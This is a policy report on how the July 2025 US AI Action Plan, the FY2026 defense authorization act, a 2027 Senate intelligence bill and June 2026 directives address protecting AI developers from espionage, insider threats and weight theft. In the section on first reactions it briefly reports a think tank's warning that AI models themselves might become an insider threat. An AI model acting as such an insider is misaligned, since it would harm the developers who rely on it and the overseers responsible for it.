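# Protection of AI companies from espionage and insider threats under the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

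## The Action Plan, the agencies and what has to be protected

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, sets out what the Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence. Most of it covers regulation, electricity, chip factories, exports and jobs. A small part covers how the government should help frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) protect their technology from spies and disloyal staff, and how it should secure the AI that its own military and intelligence agencies rely on.

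The plan originated in Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025. Section 4 of the order gave three White House advisers 180 days to submit an action plan to the president (Federal Register, 2025). Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (national security) held those posts when the plan came out, and their names appear at the end of its introduction. The plan's formal title is *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025). Kratsios's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments.

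The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The passages on protecting AI companies and government AI systems are in the first two, even though the third covers security.

Legally, the plan is a list of recommendations. Its introduction says it aims to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". It is neither a statute nor an executive order, and it gives no agency new powers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, labels the document "enacted" but adds that it applies mainly to government and not to the private sector. The parent order also has limited legal force, because its section 6 makes everything depend on available appropriations and denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court.

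The plan's security passages set no deadlines, budget or duties for companies. Other parts are sometimes specific about timing, such as the call for meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. Some recommendations also became binding at once because Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the launch, as *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes. Those orders dealt with data-center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in federal purchasing, but none addressed protecting AI companies from theft. The security recommendations therefore had no presidential directive of their own for about the first ten months. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 2026, was the first to address the subject directly.

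### What a spy would want

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but the result is a set of files. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Someone who copies the files leaves the owner's copy in place and, given enough chips, can run the model without paying for the training and without the owner's safeguards or monitoring.

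Weights lose value, though, as newer models come out. Training methods may be worth more to a rival that already has chips and engineers, because they also help it build the next model. These methods include how to choose and clean the data, which experiments failed, and which settings keep a very large training run from collapsing. The source code for training and serving the models captures some of this knowledge, but much of it is in people's heads. Business plans show a competitor what a company will build and where it will put its data centers. Access to staff is also valuable, because an engineer can explain what a stolen file leaves out or share a password.

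Theft is also not the only worry. Someone who can copy weights may be able to alter them, or tamper with the training data.

The Action Plan also encourages "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to each developer. Companies therefore need to protect whatever they decide to keep secret, which can include the methods behind an open model.

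There are four main routes to this material. The first is remote intrusion, in which an attacker gets into the company's network from outside, through a software flaw or a stolen login, and copies files. The second is an insider threat, which is harm done by someone with authorized access, such as an employee or contractor. A foreign service may have planted that person, or recruited or coerced them later, or the person may be acting alone, for money or out of a grudge. The third is through suppliers, because cloud providers, data-center operators, equipment makers and software vendors all have some access to the developer's systems. The fourth is distillation, in which a customer puts huge numbers of questions to the public product and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the model's abilities without taking the weights.

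Protection against one route often does little about the others. Encrypting stored weights hinders a burglar, but the engineers who load those weights onto servers must be able to decrypt them. Background checks on engineers do nothing about a customer with a thousand fake accounts.

The best short case for government involvement comes from Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in *Noteworthy* (2025), its annotated edition of the plan. Egan argues that rising training costs give hostile states a growing incentive to steal, and that companies lack the threat intelligence to respond proportionately. A company usually cannot know which foreign intelligence service is interested in which of its employees. Egan also wanted the help to reach data-center owners and operators as well as AI labs, and thought mandatory requirements might be necessary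 in the longer term. The plan contains no such requirements for AI developers. It relies on companies wanting the help, which seems a reasonable assumption for protecting a flagship model's weights, but less so for expensive or intrusive measures such as vetting staff.

### The agencies

Seven bodies matter most for what follows.

- The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, can write security terms into its contracts. It has no general authority over companies that do not work for it.
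- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of that department, intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect classified government networks. Its AI Security Center advises companies on protecting AI systems and cannot give them orders.
- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for the security of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, can issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies. Private firms mostly get warnings, guidance and help on request.
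- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the Intelligence Community, the group of US intelligence agencies, and can set standards for them.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and trade-secret theft inside the United States, and can search premises and make arrests.

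In July 2025 none of these bodies had a general power to tell a private AI developer how to guard its weights. The FBI's strongest powers apply once a crime is suspected.

The plan relies heavily on CAISI, which began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025 and gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee lists. They cover testing, evaluation methods, voluntary agreements, guidelines and serving as industry's main contact for AI testing and research. A month later, the Action Plan added the task of helping companies keep out spies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's center, warned in a newsletter by ETO (2025), the center's Emerging Technology Observatory, that CAISI already had a long list of priorities and might struggle to carry out everything the plan assigned to it. Ji also expected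 that cuts to government capacity could hurt the older cybersecurity arrangements that many of the plan's recommendations build on.

Some of the names changed in autumn 2026. On September 29 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The NSA's unit had become the Super Intelligence Security Center by October, and CAISI was also renamed that autumn. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on AI, was last modified the day after the order and now has the new term as its title.

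The order changed the terminology but not the agencies' powers. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that the order covers websites, correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents, and defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, Giella still found both the old and new terms on department websites, sometimes on the same page. This makes it harder to check what became of the Action Plan, since a program that seems to have vanished may only have a new title. Giella also names Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence and head of a new Super Intelligence Task Force.

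"Department of War" is a similar case. The plan uses "Department of Defense" throughout, while later orders refer to the Secretary of War. For example, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order*, the June 2, 2026 order assigns work to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, acting through components that include the NSA.

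### Who leads on what

The plan has four passages relevant to this subject, which contain eight recommendations in total. In the table, "secure by design" describes systems built from the start to resist attack rather than patched afterwards. "AI assurance" means the testing and documentation that give grounds for trusting an AI system in a given use. An information sharing and analysis center is a body through which organizations warn each other about threats.

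| Passage | What it recommends | Lead agencies | Other agencies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI innovations (Pillar I) | Work with AI developers against hackers and insiders | Defense, DHS, CAISI and "other appropriate members" of the Intelligence Community | None |
| High-security data centers (Pillar II) | Technical standards | Defense, Intelligence Community, National Security Council, NIST including CAISI | None |
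| | Wider use of classified computing | None | None |
| Secure-by-design AI (Pillar II) | Updated Defense Department AI frameworks | Defense | NIST, Director of National Intelligence |
| | An intelligence standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence | Defense, CAISI |
| Threat sharing (Pillar II) | An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | DHS | CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director |
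| | Guidance to companies on AI-specific threats | DHS | None |
| | Passing known AI vulnerabilities from agencies to companies | None | None |

*White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025), a Bloomberg Law commentary published two weeks after the launch, called the plan ambitious but vague. The complaint in its title is partly right about these eight items. Six have a named lead. But the recommendation most closely related to espionage, the first in the table, has three leads plus an open-ended group, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. That recommendation also doesn't name the FBI or the NSA, the two agencies best placed to know what foreign spies are doing. It includes them only as members of the Intelligence Community or, in the NSA's case, as part of the Defense Department.

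The verbs also affect how easily one can check whether an agency has done what it is supposed to do. It is easy to tell whether an agency has "published" a standard, but a few phone calls can count as "collaborating" with developers, and that task has no clear end point.

### How to tell whether anything happened

The broadest check on the plan so far is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, with a cutoff of August 27, 2026. It counts 103 recommendations and sorts them by what could be verified from public sources. Seven had a completed public output, 54 were partly implemented, nine were in progress, and 33 were not publicly verifiable. The audit concludes that a majority made progress, which is true if the completed and partly implemented recommendations are counted together (61 of 103, or 59%), though those with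 completed outputs make up about 7% of the total.

Public verification is a sensible minimum, but a low bar. A document, program or decision that anyone can look up is better evidence than an official's assurance that work is under way. But by the audit's own account, most of its evidence consists of things like guidance, requests for information, task forces and program announcements, and the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. One of the clearest successes it records is a set of tools that help agencies buy AI. There is still little evidence that purchasing has improved, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

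The totals also give every recommendation the same weight, so a revised playbook counts as much as a national data-center program. The "partly implemented" category is very broad. A count also can't show that the plan caused the work. The Energy Department, for example, had identified 16 possible data-center sites in April 2025, three months before the plan was published.

The 33 recommendations classed as "not publicly verifiable" are the difficult group for security work, because the category covers both recommendations that agencies ignored and those they carried out in secret, without distinguishing them. An agency that briefs an AI company about a foreign recruitment attempt, for example, has good reason not to disclose it. For security measures, the lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that an agency did not act, and it is not evidence that the agency succeeded.

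The audit's text does not give a status for each of the eight security items. It mentions a NIST draft on the security of AI data centers, a new government cloud for classified nuclear data, and NSPM-11's instructions on high-security computing and security partnerships with companies. It does not mention the AI-ISAC or the intelligence standard on AI assurance. CSET's online tracker (2025) lists who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what type of action the plan calls for, but it has no column for progress, and its data date from November 6, 2025. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report tied to the 103 recommendations. Until one exists, the only way to learn what happened to the security items is to look for each one's public output separately.

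## The recommendation to help AI developers against hackers and insiders

The recommendation most directly about espionage is a single sentence in Pillar I, under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". It calls for the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and other intelligence agencies to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that the private sector can actively protect its innovations from security risks, listed as "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The sentence does not mention protecting the government's own innovations, although the heading does.

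Under the recommendation's wording, agencies start the work, but companies protect their own systems with their own staff and can decline the help. The recommendation also explicitly covers insiders, which makes the job harder. An agency can send the same notice about a software flaw to every company, but a warning about an insider concerns one person at one company, and the agency may have to reveal how it came to suspect that person before the company can act.

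The recommendation leaves out most of what a company would want to know. It does not define "leading" developers, so the group could be four firms or twenty. Read literally, it excludes the cloud providers and data-center operators whose machines hold the model weights, which is why Egan of CNAS wanted the help to reach them too. It also does not specify the form of the help, which could be a classified briefing, a team of government hackers testing the company's defenses, or a phone number.

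The recommendation also sets no standard of security. The plan's passage on military and intelligence data centers at least names the opponent, "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The sentence on developers has no equivalent, although stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping a criminal gang. It also leaves open who would pay for the protection and how to measure success.

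### What companies and researchers had asked for

The public consultation of early 2025 gives a better idea of what such help could include. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for proposals in February and accepted them until March 15. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CNAS among the respondents.

Anthropic (2025) devoted part of its submission to the security of frontier labs and began its argument with export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to slow the training of powerful models in rival countries. Someone who steals a trained model does not need to buy the chips to train it, so a single theft could seriously undermine the policy.

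Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for people in the industry. A company can't make much use of a classified warning if its engineers have no clearances. Anthropic also asked for NIST standards for the computing clusters that train and run models, and for "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. As an incentive, it suggested writing security requirements into federal AI contracts.

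OpenAI (2025) also wanted classified threat intelligence, including on Chinese economic espionage. It proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which the government would learn about companies' models through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department. In return, participating companies would also get an easier path to government contracts, strong protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws on frontier-model security. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states at the time. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

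The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a much less specific submission. Its *FMF Response* (2025) supported voluntary government testing of models and more information-sharing on national security risks, but made no specific request about theft or insiders.

Researchers outside the companies mostly asked for more structure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, argued in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that even the richest company might be unable to counter foreign intelligence operations alone. It wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, covering developers, cloud firms and chipmakers, and to make DHS responsible for helping them. It also wanted a White House directive setting out each agency's role,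 so that companies would not have to navigate a "maze" of offices.

The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones" where the government would speed up permits and help with power supply for very large AI clusters. In return, firms that built there would have to accept security commitments. The government would help them screen personnel, check suppliers and run penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in.

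The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, proposed in *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) that the government support preparations for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of a scale for protection against state attackers, but leave each lab to decide whether to adopt it. IST's SL5 Task Force aimed to enable labs to make the switch within one to three months of that decision. IST also wanted limited antitrust exemptions so that competing labs could solve shared security problems together.

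The final plan kept the voluntary approach but little of this detail. Some of the requests reappear elsewhere in the plan but apply to different groups. Anthropic had asked for threat-sharing channels for frontier labs, and the plan recommends a sharing center for critical infrastructure sectors. Anthropic and others had asked for security standards for AI computing clusters in general, but the plan's data-center standards cover only military and intelligence use. OpenAI had proposed a single point of contact with the government, whereas the plan names three lead agencies and an open-ended group of others. The plan's sentence on developers does not include clearances, purchasing incentives, antitrust relief or permits in exchange for security.

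On the day the plan was launched, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The examples it discussed at length were about energy, permits and government use of AI. The plan and Anthropic's submission have the same goal for lab security, but several respondents had urged it, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the recommendation.

### First reactions

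Security researchers mostly liked the recommendation and described what it would need. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI counted the emphasis on physical and cyber security for frontier labs among the plan's best features. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

In staff comments published by IAPS, Christopher Covino called protecting companies from foreign states "critical" and suggested a comprehensive federal threat-sharing program, specialized teams to test companies' defenses, faster declassification of relevant intelligence, and clear roles for CISA and the NSA. Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, questioned whether agencies that were losing staff and money would prioritize the plan's security parts, which had no executive order behind them. Officials with limited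 resources will tend to carry out presidential orders first. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive also raised concerns about capacity, reporting that CAISI had struggled as NIST lost AI and cybersecurity experts and that CISA had laid off staff.

IST (2025) welcomed closer work with industry but pointed out that private labs need the kind of protection the plan reserves for military and intelligence data centers. This objection is serious because the companies train the models before the government installs them anywhere, so a spy who finds the classified data center too difficult can target the developer instead. IST also warned that the models themselves might become an insider threat, and the words "and others" in the recommendation are broad enough to cover that possibility.

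In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the principle but noted that some risks went unmentioned. His most common objection to the plan as a whole was that its provisions were too weak to achieve their goals.

The strongest criticism came from Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, who called American AI security "dangerously inadequate" in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* and thought it hopeless to expect companies to defend themselves against a determined state. Arnold relied heavily on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. It also described a way to reconstruct the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. These examples show that weaknesses exist, but not that anyone has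 stolen a frontier model this way, and a technique that works on a small model may not work on a very large one.

Arnold wanted the strictest rules only for high-risk models. Developers of these models would use government-audited data centers, treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets, and employ people with federal clearances and continuing insider-threat training. Arnold also wanted the FBI's Counterintelligence Division involved, but thought prosecutions were not enough because they usually start after the spy has gained access.

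### The first ten months

When the plan came out, CAISI's predecessor had already signed agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic, which expected the partnership to continue. The agreements were for testing models for national security risks, such as whether a model would help someone develop a biological weapon. Such testing can expose flaws in a model's safeguards, but it does little to prevent espionage, such as an employee copying files.

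The Defense Department had more leverage because it was a customer. IAPS noted in July 2025 that the department had recently announced contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the November 2025 CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers found that AI labs' existing voluntary commitments to share information with the government already faced hurdles. They expected these commitments to prove insufficient as the companies had more to lose from openness. They described the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. They were mainly concerned with what companies tell the government, while protection against spies also requires the government to warn companies. But an agency will have trouble telling a company which foreign hacking technique to worry about if it doesn't know how the company stores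 its weights.

Congress then addressed AI security in the defense authorization act of December 2025, and in June 2026 the president ordered agencies to form security partnerships with companies. Agencies may have helped developers before then without disclosing it. The Wilson Center's audit is of little use for this earlier period because the June order is all it mentions about company security partnerships.

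The testing agreements, the defense contracts and the CNAS findings show that the government and the leading developers were in regular contact, but not that an agency helped a particular developer stop a hacker or an insider, or that the plan made any company more secure. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan by July 2026.

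### Whether voluntary help is enough

One argument for making the help voluntary is that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, as Egan and colleagues observed. Officials writing rules for a training cluster would therefore depend heavily on the engineers they were regulating. Strong security can also slow research, and IST wanted the labs to judge when the added protection was worth the delay.

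Speed and trust are other advantages. An agency can share a warning without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and a company that suspects a break-in has less reason to hide it from an agency that can help than from one that can also impose a fine. Supporters of light regulation add, in Arnold's summary, that companies already have good reasons to keep their technology out of Chinese hands.

Each of these arguments has a decent reply. Companies know their own systems but often don't know who is attacking them. Voluntary help can begin quickly, but the expensive part of security is slow either way. Arnold pointed out that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A law can require companies to report break-ins while keeping the reports confidential and limiting the penalties.

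IFP argued that AI and computing firms invest too little in defense against foreign states, and called this a "market failure". This can happen when a company bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a security measure costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it $50 million on average, which is less than the measure costs. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $10 billion, the measure saves $550 million on average overall and is worth buying.

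According to IFP, competition makes this worse because a developer that spends enough to keep out top Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its rivals. A company that wants stronger security might therefore wait until its rivals improve theirs too.

Government briefings can solve part of this problem. If secret intelligence convinced the board that the threat was much greater than it had thought, and that the measure would cut the chance of theft by 15 percentage points, the expected saving would rise to $150 million and the company would buy the measure. Voluntary help works well in this case because the company lacked information that only the government had. But a briefing doesn't make the company bear the country's $10 billion loss. If a measure is worthwhile only when that loss is counted, somebody has to pay the company to adopt it, make adoption a condition of something the company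 wants, or require it.

Security requirements also have problems. IFP listed several existing federal security standards as possible starting points, but acknowledged that they did not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers. It also noted in March 2025 that no AI training data center had reached even Security Level 4, one step below the top, so a law requiring that level immediately would have set a standard that no existing center met.

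If applied strictly, Arnold's proposal for clearances could remove many of the people who build the models, some of whom might go to work for a competitor overseas. Federal clearances normally require citizenship, and most researchers in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad, according to IFP. IST called for easier visas for the best AI researchers but also warned that foreign intelligence services may give assignments to students from their countries. Arnold also proposed identifying high-risk models by traits such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, which would require tests that companies couldn't easily dispute.

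IFP's bargain avoids some of these difficulties, because a company that wants faster permits and more power can decide whether the security conditions are worth it. But it gives the government no leverage over a company that can build without that help. Egan and colleagues suggested that the White House science office and CAISI work out in advance how to make information-sharing and testing for dangerous capabilities mandatory, in case the voluntary arrangements failed. Officials could prepare mandatory security requirements for the labs in the same way, though they would first have to decide how secure a lab needs to be.

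## The security provisions of the 2026 defense authorization act

Five months after the Action Plan came out, Congress put part of the plan's aim into law through the defense authorization act, which it passes each year to set policy for the Pentagon. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe the annual act as one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it a convenient way to pass AI measures that might fail on their own. They counted nearly two dozen AI measures in the act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025).

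Two of these measures deal with the theft of AI. Section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to write security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 6601, in the intelligence division of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), orders the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign states. Unlike the Action Plan's recommendation to work with developers, these are legal duties, but they fall on officials, and neither section by itself requires a company to do anything. Neither section mentions the Action Plan, so it is hard to tell how much Congress took from it.

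### Section 1513: the AI the Pentagon buys

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which covers any company whose agreement with the Defense Department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI that the department acquires. The text therefore covers both developers and cloud providers.

Section 1513 would also protect more than one might expect from a purchasing rule. Its definition includes model weights, source code, training data, the software used to evaluate the system, and details of the methods used to develop it, which together make up most of what a spy would want. The Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules for contractors mainly protect sensitive government information that a company holds, so they would not usually cover a commercial developer's own weights.

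The framework must address insider threats, supply chain risks (including counterfeit parts and poisoned training data), tampering by adversaries, and the exposure or theft of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The insider provision refers to risks "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". Read literally, this covers a soldier or civil servant who misuses a model, but not an engineer at the developer who copies it. The theft provision would still cover the engineer, so the department could write rules for contractors' staff. But the section does not oblige it to require background checks or limits on access inside the company.

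For the most capable systems, the law's strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", a legal category that includes the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. The Action Plan's sentence on developers set no such benchmark, and IST had objected that the plan reserved this level of protection for government data centers. Section 1513 could extend it to some private labs through their contracts.

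Other clauses favor lighter rules. The requirements must be proportionate to the risk and, where practicable, "narrowly tailored" to what each company does. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this balancing with an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act became law. The memo included the line "speed wins". They expected the department to favor speed and thought Congress might have to press it to weigh the two properly.

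### How the requirements would reach a company

A requirement would have to pass through four steps:

1. The department writes the framework, consulting industry and academia. The framework has to include a plan with timelines, funding and ways to measure progress.
2. The department amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for Pentagon contracts, or takes "other similar action".
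3. Contracting officers put the new terms into AI contracts.
4. The company carries them out, and somebody checks.

No company has a new obligation until the third step. The law gives no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only fixed date is for a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, which fell on June 16, 2026. Section 1512, a companion provision on the Pentagon's own AI security policy, is firmer: the department had 180 days to establish the policy, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

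For the fourth step, Congress wanted the department to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking that contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. CMMC grew out of the defense act for fiscal year 2020, but the department finalized it only in autumn 2025, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC For AI?* (2026). If the AI rules took as long, they would arrive around 2031, too late to protect most of the models on sale in 2025 while they were still valuable.

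### An example

Suppose a developer sells the Pentagon Model A, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The developer also sells Model A to the public and is training a successor, Model B, which the Pentagon has not bought.

| Part of the business | Would section 1513 reach it? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's copy of Model A | Yes |
| Training data, code and methods behind Model A | Yes, because the definition lists them |
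| The public's copy of Model A | Unclear |
| Model B, still in training | No, apart from any code and methods it shares with Model A |
| The cloud company | Yes, if it has its own agreement with the department; as a subcontractor, only if the contract rules extend to it |
| Public customers who distill Model A | Probably not |
| Business plans and chip orders | No |

The publicly available copy of a model matters because its weights may be identical to those in the Pentagon's copy. If the rules cover only the Pentagon's copy, the developer could lock that copy in a secure facility and leave the same file on its commercial servers. This would make the model soldiers use harder to tamper with, but it would do almost nothing to prevent theft. If the rules cover the weights wherever they are, they would apply to much of the company's infrastructure and be far more expensive. The definition supports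 the broad reading but the tailoring clause supports the narrow one, so the department would have to choose when it writes the contract rules.

A spy would probably prefer Model B, which the framework would not cover until the Pentagon bought it. By then, its weights could have spent months on the developer's systems without any of these protections.

### Section 6601: guidance from the NSA

This provision grew out of proposals for an "AI security playbook". Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write one, FedScoop reported. The playbook would address the theft of model weights, insider threats and cyberespionage, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. A version in the intelligence bill also listed protecting weights and mitigating insider threats,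 according to ClearanceJobs.

As enacted, section 6601 requires "security guidance" but does not mention model weights or insiders. The NSA director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI that foreign states could use for theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help those states if they got access. The guidance must also include strategies for detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. The theft of weights and the recruitment of engineers both fall within these requirements, but the NSA could comply while saying little about either.

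The section imposes no duties on companies. The NSA may work with them voluntarily and may provide computing resources. The agency must publish the guidance, but its director may issue it at a classified level and decide who receives it. The section sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress. The guidance could become binding if the Defense Department copied it into contracts under section 1513, though Congress did not ask for that. Unlike section 1513, the guidance can help a developer that sells nothing to the government.

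### What had appeared by December 2026

There is no public sign of the section 1513 framework or of a DFARS change to carry it out. The June 16 update was meant for congressional committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public record does not show whether the department delivered it.

The NSA's output is also hard to judge. In late July 2026, its list of AI news had one item dated after the act was signed, a June 22 joint statement with four allied countries' cyber agencies about AI and cyber risk. No public document identified as the section 6601 guidance has come to light since, though a classified version may exist.

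On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, the certification program that Congress wanted to extend. That phase would have required certifications from outside assessors starting on November 10. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, calling the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in new suppliers quickly. Davies blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors. The department planned a 60-day review and, near the end of it, was still working through more than 1,100 responses from industry, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD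 with CMMC* (2026).

The suspension doesn't cancel section 1513, under which the department is to build on existing programs only as far as feasible. The older duties to protect sensitive information and report incidents also remain. But contractors now mostly assess themselves, with some government checks. They can find a missing password policy this way, but self-assessment is a poor test of whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

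### What S. 4615 would change

The Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, reached the Senate calendar on May 20, 2026. Its AI provisions would add to the NSA's work and leave section 1513 unchanged.

Section 701, the most relevant provision, would have the NSA's AI Security Center run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI companies. The center could warn a company about signs of a break-in, foreign efforts to sabotage its systems, or attempts to extract and copy a model's abilities. It would prepare less classified versions of its intelligence so that companies could use them. Information that companies gave in return would be exempt from public-records requests. This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2025.

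The pilot covers only those who provide AI or essential infrastructure to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The bill forbids it from setting standards or best practices, so a company could learn that a foreign service was targeting it and take no action. The bill also defines a participant as a "United States citizen", a term that normally describes a person rather than a company, although other clauses refer to participants' employees.

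Section 704 would have the center offer outside researchers a subsidized place to test AI security. The center would share what it learned with model vendors, who could decide whether to act on it. The section amends the same part of the law as section 6601. As drafted, it would keep the NSA's duty to write guidance, still with no deadline, but the cross-references in the provision setting out that duty would point to the new testing program. Section 710 would make the NSA check whether the government's process for deciding when to disclose security flaws can handle flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft.

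The bill's changes to criminal law would protect every American developer, with or without a government contract. Economic espionage law covers theft for the benefit of organizations that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. The bill would add any organization based in a "covered nation", a category that includes China and Russia. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that a private Chinese AI company was under state control. The bill would also make it a crime to knowingly send a trade secret abroad without authorization, punishable by up to five years in prison. As written, the offense doesn't require proof of who was supposed to benefit, which could help in a case against an employee acting alone. These changes might deter some thefts, though Arnold's objection that prosecutions come too late would still apply.

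### Procurement as a lever

Unlike voluntary help, a contract can expose a company that falsely certifies its security to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Mayer Brown notes that false cybersecurity certifications have often led to investigations and settlements. The Pentagon can also pay for the extra security through the contract price, which is one answer to IFP's market-failure argument.

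Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon's buying power to influence security standards well beyond defense. That is plausible for measures that are hard to limit to one customer. For example, if the same engineers work on the government and commercial versions of a model, it may be simpler to control access for all of them. It is less plausible for isolated data centers, because a developer can build a small one for the Pentagon and keep everything else where it is.

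The provisions have an obvious weakness, which is that a developer can avoid them by declining to sell to the Pentagon. In the CMMC memo, Davies complained that the program was driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense contracts. A frontier developer could afford to comply more easily than a small manufacturer, but it may also need the Pentagon less if most of its revenue comes from commercial customers. Protecting a whole training cluster to the standard of a national security system could cost more than the contract is worth.

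The Pentagon is also under orders to buy quickly, which leaves it less room to insist on security work that takes years. Basumallik and colleagues note that NSPM-11 gave it 120 days to review its purchasing so that it could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. Its leverage over a company lasts only as long as their contract, and a dispute over contract terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic had already broken out by February 2026.

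Congress could have Pentagon contracts require AI suppliers to protect their unreleased models, including those still in training, as a condition of selling their current ones. Section 1513 doesn't require this, because its definition covers only the systems the Pentagon acquires and their components.

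## The June 2026 directives on AI companies' security

In June 2026, President Trump issued two directives that came closer than any previously announced government measure to carrying out the Action Plan's sentence on protecting AI developers. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, invited companies to give the government early access to unreleased models. NSPM-11, signed on June 5, ordered defense and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with companies.

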